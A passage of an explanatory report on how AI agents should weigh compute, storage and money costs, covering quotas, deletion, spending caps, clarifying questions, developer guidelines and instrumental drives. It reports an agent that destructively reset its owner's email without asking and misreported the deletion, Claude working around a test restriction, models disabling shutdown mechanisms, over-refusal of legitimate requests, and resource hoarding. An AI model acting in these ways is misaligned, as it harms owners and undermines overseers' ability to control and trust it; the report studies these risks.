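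All of this work measures the amount of text or the number of entries. At four characters per token, even 400,000 tokens take up only about 1.6 megabytes, less than 0.01% of a 20-gigabyte disk. An agent could learn to manage its notes perfectly and still fill the disk with downloads and logs. Some systems, including *CrystalMem* (Wu and Huang, 2026), enforce limits in bytes, but they follow rules their designers wrote. No published work appears to train an agent to stay within a disk quota.

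A developer could adapt the rewards that Lamb and colleagues used for steps and tokens. The harness would show the agent its free space at every turn, and a run would fail if it left more data behind than its quota allowed. The reward would also need a large penalty for deleting files that belong to someone else, because otherwise the quickest way to meet the quota might be to delete the owner's largest folder.

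### Deletion as a risk of its own

Agents may not recover deleted information even when they have room for it again. Wu and Huang reduced agents' memory quotas in steps to a quarter of their original size and then restored them. Agents that deleted their least recently used entries ended 17.5 percentage points below their original performance. Deleting the least valuable entries instead reduced the loss to 6.6 points. CrystalMem lost only 1.1 points because it shortens entries in stages and keeps enough of each to rebuild it later.

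An agent can also destroy things that its owner needs. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher who did not own the agent, Ash, emailed it a made-up password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her twice to confirm, and then reset it. It never asked its owner, who had to reinstall the mail system by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

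In another case, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files after one of them asked it to, but the names remained in its current context window. An agent that deletes information from one store should check the others before reporting that the information is gone.

Owners can combine several safeguards, which suit different kinds of data.

| Safeguard | Where it works well | Main weakness |
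|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Logs and temporary files with a known useful life | Deletes valuable items that are rarely needed, such as the invoices |
| Quota | Limiting the space that one agent, folder or sender can fill | Blocks new work when full, or leads the agent to delete in a hurry |
| Archiving | Items that are seldom needed and hard to recreate | Frees disk space only if the archive is compressed or stored elsewhere |
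| Asking the owner first | Files the agent did not create, or cannot recreate | Takes the owner's time, and the answer may come too late |

Quotas and careful deletion can conflict. *MemRefine* (2026) shrinks a memory store toward a set size by having a model delete or merge similar entries. It stops when the remaining entries all contain unique facts, even if the store is still too large. *Memory-R2* (2026) tells its memory manager to delete an entry only when new information proves it false, not merely because it is out of date. Both rules protect information, but if the store is still over its quota, the owner has to provide more space or choose what to lose.

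Asking the owner about every file would be wasteful. If a question takes a dollar's worth of the owner's time, that dollar could instead pay to store a gigabyte for ten months. It makes more sense to ask about large files, or when space is running out.

An agent can safely delete files that it created for the current task and can recreate, provided it knows which ones they are. The owner can make this easy by giving the agent its own working folder, with a quota and an expiry date, and denying it permission to delete anything elsewhere. If the agent is unsure about a file in that folder, it can move the file to a holding area for a month before deleting it. The holding area needs space too. An agent that discards a gigabyte a day would fill 30 gigabytes in a month, more than a 20-gigabyte disk can hold.

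## Judging whether a request deserves what it costs

Most of the methods described so far help an agent once it has accepted a task. The agent can often save more by first working out whether the owner would think the result justifies the computing and storage it would use. If not, the agent seldom has to refuse outright, because changing one detail, such as when the work should stop, can make the task worthwhile.

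### The quantities to compare

For each way of handling a request, the agent estimates

net value = *p* × *V* − expected cost − *A*

*V* is what the finished work is worth to the owner, and *p* is the chance that the agent finishes it. *A* is the profit that the same resources would bring if the agent used them for something else. The expected cost has to include runaways, in which something loops or keeps growing. If a run normally costs *C* but has a chance *q* of running away to a much larger cost *L*, then

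expected cost = (1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × *L*

Refusing has a net value of 0, so the agent should refuse only if every other option comes out negative.

*A* matters most when the budget is fixed. Suppose an agent has $10 left for the day and receives a request that is worth $30 and would cost the full $10, for a profit of $20. If five other requests are waiting, each worth $20 and costing $2, the agent should do those instead, because together they would use the same $10 and bring a profit of $90.

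### How a cap changes the answer

Suppose a request is worth $20 and normally costs $2, but has a 1% chance of running out of control, costing $5,000 and producing nothing useful. Suppose also that the agent has no other work waiting.

| | No cap | $10 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of ordinary runs | $1.98 | $1.98 |
| Expected cost of runaways | $50.00 | $0.10 |
| Total expected cost | $51.98 | $2.08 |
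| Expected value of the result | $19.80 | $19.80 |
| Net value | −$32.18 | $17.72 |

The agent should decline the request without the cap and accept it with the cap. An agent that judged by experience could easily accept the uncapped request by mistake, because it has a 37% chance of doing 100 such jobs without seeing a runaway.

Without a cap, the job is worth doing only if the chance of a runaway is below 0.36%. The agent would need more than 830 runs with no runaway to be 95% confident of that. With the cap, the job is worth doing unless that chance exceeds 64%, so a very rough estimate is enough.

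A tighter cap can lose more than it saves. If the costs of ordinary runs varied as much as in Smékal's tests of Kimi K3, a $4 cap would cut off about 1% of them. The cap would lose about 18 cents of value per request and save only 6 cents on runaways.

A termination condition can serve the same purpose as a cap. For example, the instruction "monitor this file until Friday" limits how long a forgotten process can run. If the owner doesn't give an end date, the agent can propose one.

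The cap has to actually stop spending, though. Neely (2026) points out in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* that a budget alert is not a spending limit. Amazon's cloud business has begun to offer limits that pause a project's resources, but only to some customers and mainly for experimental work. An agent with only an alert should use the "no cap" column.

### Who is asking

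*V* is the value to the owner, which may be very different from the value to the person who asks. A stranger who wants a file monitored may gain from it while the owner gains nothing. But refusing every non-owner would be too strict, because some of their requests are worth a good deal to the owner, as when a customer asks a shop's agent about an order.

The chance of a runaway also depends on the sender. The 1% in the example describes ordinary requests, but someone trying to waste the owner's money will look for a request that causes a runaway and send it repeatedly. With a $10 cap on each run, 500 such messages would still cost $5,000. The owner needs a limit on the total that all outsiders can use, since an attacker can write from many accounts.

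The agent may also be wrong about who sent a request. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority, and one of their case studies involves someone posing as an agent's owner. An agent should confirm the requester's identity through a channel that outsiders can't use before it commits a lot of resources.

### Options between obeying and refusing

A cheaper version of a job can be better than the original even when the original is worth its cost. Suppose the owner asks for the main causes of 1,000 customer complaints. Reading all of them costs $40 and produces a report worth $60, for a net value of $20. Reading a random 100 costs $4 and produces a slightly less reliable report worth $50, for a net value of $46. Reading the other 900 would add $10 of value for $36. If the agent uses the sample, it has to tell the owner, who may otherwise trust the report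 too much.

A time limit suits work that is useful at any stage, such as searching for suppliers, better than it suits rewriting a program.

The agent can also quote a price in advance and let the owner decide. Agents forecast costs poorly, so the quote should include a stopping point as well as a range, for example $3 to $6 with a stop at $10. The stopping point limits the owner's spending even if the range is wrong. Preparing a quote also uses tokens, so it makes little sense for a job that costs a few cents.

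### When a question costs more than it saves

Asking the owner a question takes the owner's time and delays the work. Like any other way of gathering information, it is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does.

Suppose a report has a 70% chance of being worth $20 to the owner and a 30% chance of being worthless because the owner already has one. Answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the owner's time.

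| Cost of the report | Best choice without asking | Net value without asking | Net value if the agent asks, before the dollar | Gain from asking, after the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Write it | $12.00 | $12.60 | −$0.40 |
| $8 | Write it | $6.00 | $8.40 | $1.40 |
| $15 | Refuse | $0 | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| $19 | Refuse | $0 | $0.70 | −$0.30 |

The agent should write the report if it would cost less than about $3.30, and ask first if it would cost between about $3.30 and $18.60. If it would cost more, the agent should refuse, since even a favourable answer would leave little profit.

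These sums are for a question that affects only one job. If the same uncertainty comes up every day, one answer can apply to fifty jobs, which makes even the $2 report worth asking about. Owners can save themselves and the agent time by stating their preferences in advance.

Agents that ask many questions don't always ask the right ones. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents readily requested detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Yet one of those agents started two endless scripts without asking how long they should run.

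### What developers have written about cost

Two AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both cover some of these choices. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The first edition, as OpenAI announced it, included a default to be "thorough but efficient". By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had added much more specific rules for agents:

- The agent and user must share an agreed scope, which covers the tasks the agent may pursue, acceptable side effects such as time or money spent, and when the agent must pause for approval.
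- The scope should be a structured record with fields for the latest time and maximum cost, so that software can enforce it.
- Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.
- Acquiring resources and starting sub-agents are prohibited unless the instructions explicitly authorise them, and sub-agents must keep to the same scope.

OpenAI counted even generating tokens as a side effect, because it uses the user's time and money. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a price. The agent proposes a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for approval before booking anything. The rules also discourage asking about trivial steps, because this could teach users to approve everything automatically.

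The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, describes the new rule on costly actions, under which the model should state its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if a supplier's bank details have changed.

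In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar in practice to the previous one, but one change affects resource use. OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where users can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this, although users could already agree to a wider scope. A separate rule, still at root level, requires models to treat side effects as real even in what looks like a test, so an agent can't justify a large bill by assuming that the money isn't real.

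Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on structured records. Claude should behave like a conscientious professional, which includes staying within what it was asked and authorised to do. If a plan looks mistaken, Claude should raise the problem but respect the decision of the person it works for.

Anthropic also counts time spent waiting for a human as a loss. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing other work, or make choices that are easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. The constitution also allows Claude to bring work to an orderly close or seek human attention if no human seems to know that a process is still running, or if activity keeps growing around a settled question.

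Both documents contain rules that apply to requests from strangers. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text that arrives through a tool, such as an email the agent opens, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions in such material as information, not orders. These rules work only if the harness labels messages correctly. If it presents a stranger's chat message as coming from the user, the model may give the stranger a user's authority.

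These are statements of intent. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### What experiments have tested

Researchers have tested clarifying questions more directly than judgments of value. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave agents incomplete descriptions of software problems. The agents struggled to tell which descriptions were incomplete. When they interacted with a simulated user, their performance improved by up to 74%, so a large part of the difficulty was recognising when to ask.

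Training can help. For *CollabLLM*, also from 2025, Wu, Galley and colleagues trained a small model on simulated conversations, rewarding it for how well the whole conversation turned out and penalizing length. In a study with 201 people, the trained model reduced the time they spent by about 10%. The penalty counts the length a question adds to the conversation, but not the work a good question might prevent.

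The budget rewards in earlier experiments came close to teaching proportionate effort, since agents learned to use less when their budgets were smaller. But those rewards generally gave every solved task the same value, so the agents had no reason to work harder on a $100 job than on a ten-cent one. Lin and colleagues let agents report that a task was impossible within its budget, but none of these experiments measured whether agents could refuse a task that was possible but not worth doing.

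A developer could test this judgment by assigning each task a value, from ten cents to $100, and scoring the agent by the value it delivers minus the cost of the resources it uses. Some tasks should be worth less than they cost. The test should count both the worthwhile requests that the agent refuses and the wasteful ones that it accepts. The value should be left unstated in some cases, since real owners seldom mention one.

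### Who should judge the value

People who want agents to judge value can point out that owners can't foresee every request. An owner who sets a $10 limit hasn't decided whether each job is worth $10, and may be asleep when a stranger's message arrives. The agent also sees things the owner doesn't, such as a tool failing for the fifteenth time, and could stop there, whereas the limit alone would let it continue until the money ran out.

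Others want owners to set the limits and agents to follow instructions within them. An agent rarely knows what a result is worth to its owner. It might refuse to spend $50 on a poem because it doesn't know the poem is for the owner's wedding. OpenAI's current Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection doesn't count as the user's decision.

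Mistaken refusals can also cost more than correct ones save. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, and 980 of them have a net value of $18 each. The other 20 would each use up a $10 cap and produce nothing, wasting $200 in total. An agent that refuses all 20 saves that $200, but if it also refuses 5% of the good requests, it loses the owner $882. To come out ahead, it would have to refuse fewer than about 1.1% of the good requests, and a better cap would lower that threshold by leaving less waste to prevent.

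Relying on obedience can also fail, because an agent may not respect the limit. Neely describes an October 2026 Anthropic report in which Claude, when it could not finish a test task as given, sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access during its internal tests until it had shown that its monitoring worked.

The two sides conflict less if the agent judges how much computing and storage a job will use and the owner judges what the job is worth, since each usually has better information about that part. The agent may then cut waste that doesn't affect the result, add an end date, or propose a version that uses less, but it leaves the final decision on legitimate work to the owner. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a product with a similar arrangement, in which users give always-on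 agents their goals and define what the agents may do on their own. The agent still has to judge value when the owner is unavailable or an outsider is asking, and a small standing allowance limits the harm if it judges badly.

### Agents that guard resources for themselves

A deeper worry is that an agent trained to protect resources might come to protect them for its own purposes. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, is the usual starting point. Omohundro argues that a system that chooses whichever actions best serve its goal has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy and to use them efficiently, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. His example is a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being unplugged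 even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

An owner wants a budget-keeping agent to use resources efficiently, but saving becomes a problem when the agent can use what it saves for something other than the owner's work. An agent with a monthly allowance and a long-term goal, for example, might refuse small legitimate requests to keep its balance high, or seek a larger allowance than it needs. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibited models from pursuing self-preservation or the accumulation of computing power as goals, and the current edition requires models to support correction and shutdown.

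Later work has strengthened and narrowed the argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem applies to agents that act optimally, which trained models may not do. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave more choices open later, but have no general bias towards acquiring resources.

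Some evidence suggests that models resist being stopped. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish simple tasks, even when told to allow the shutdown. This could come from a drive like the one Omohundro described, or from training that rewarded finishing tasks above all else. In either case, such an agent would probably also overrun a budget.

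Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested a remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If an agent is uncertain what its owner values, and the owner decides well, the agent serves its own goal best by letting the owner stop it. The reasoning is the same as for asking a question. In the $15 report example, letting the owner decide is worth $3.50, while acting without permission loses $1 on average.

This incentive weakens if the agent is confident or the owner makes mistakes. For the $2 report, the agent gains 60 cents by letting the owner decide, if the owner's time is free. But if the owner gives the wrong answer more than about 4.5% of the time, the agent does better by ignoring the owner. So uncertainty alone is not a reliable reason for an agent to accept being stopped.

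Developers can also remove much of the motive for hoarding by penalising each training run for the resources it uses and never letting the agent carry unused budget into the next run. The agent then has a reason to economise but gains nothing by saving up. This is harder to do for an always-on agent with a monthly allowance, because what it saves on Monday may help its owner on Friday. The owner could keep the unused allowance outside the agent's control and decide each day how much to release.
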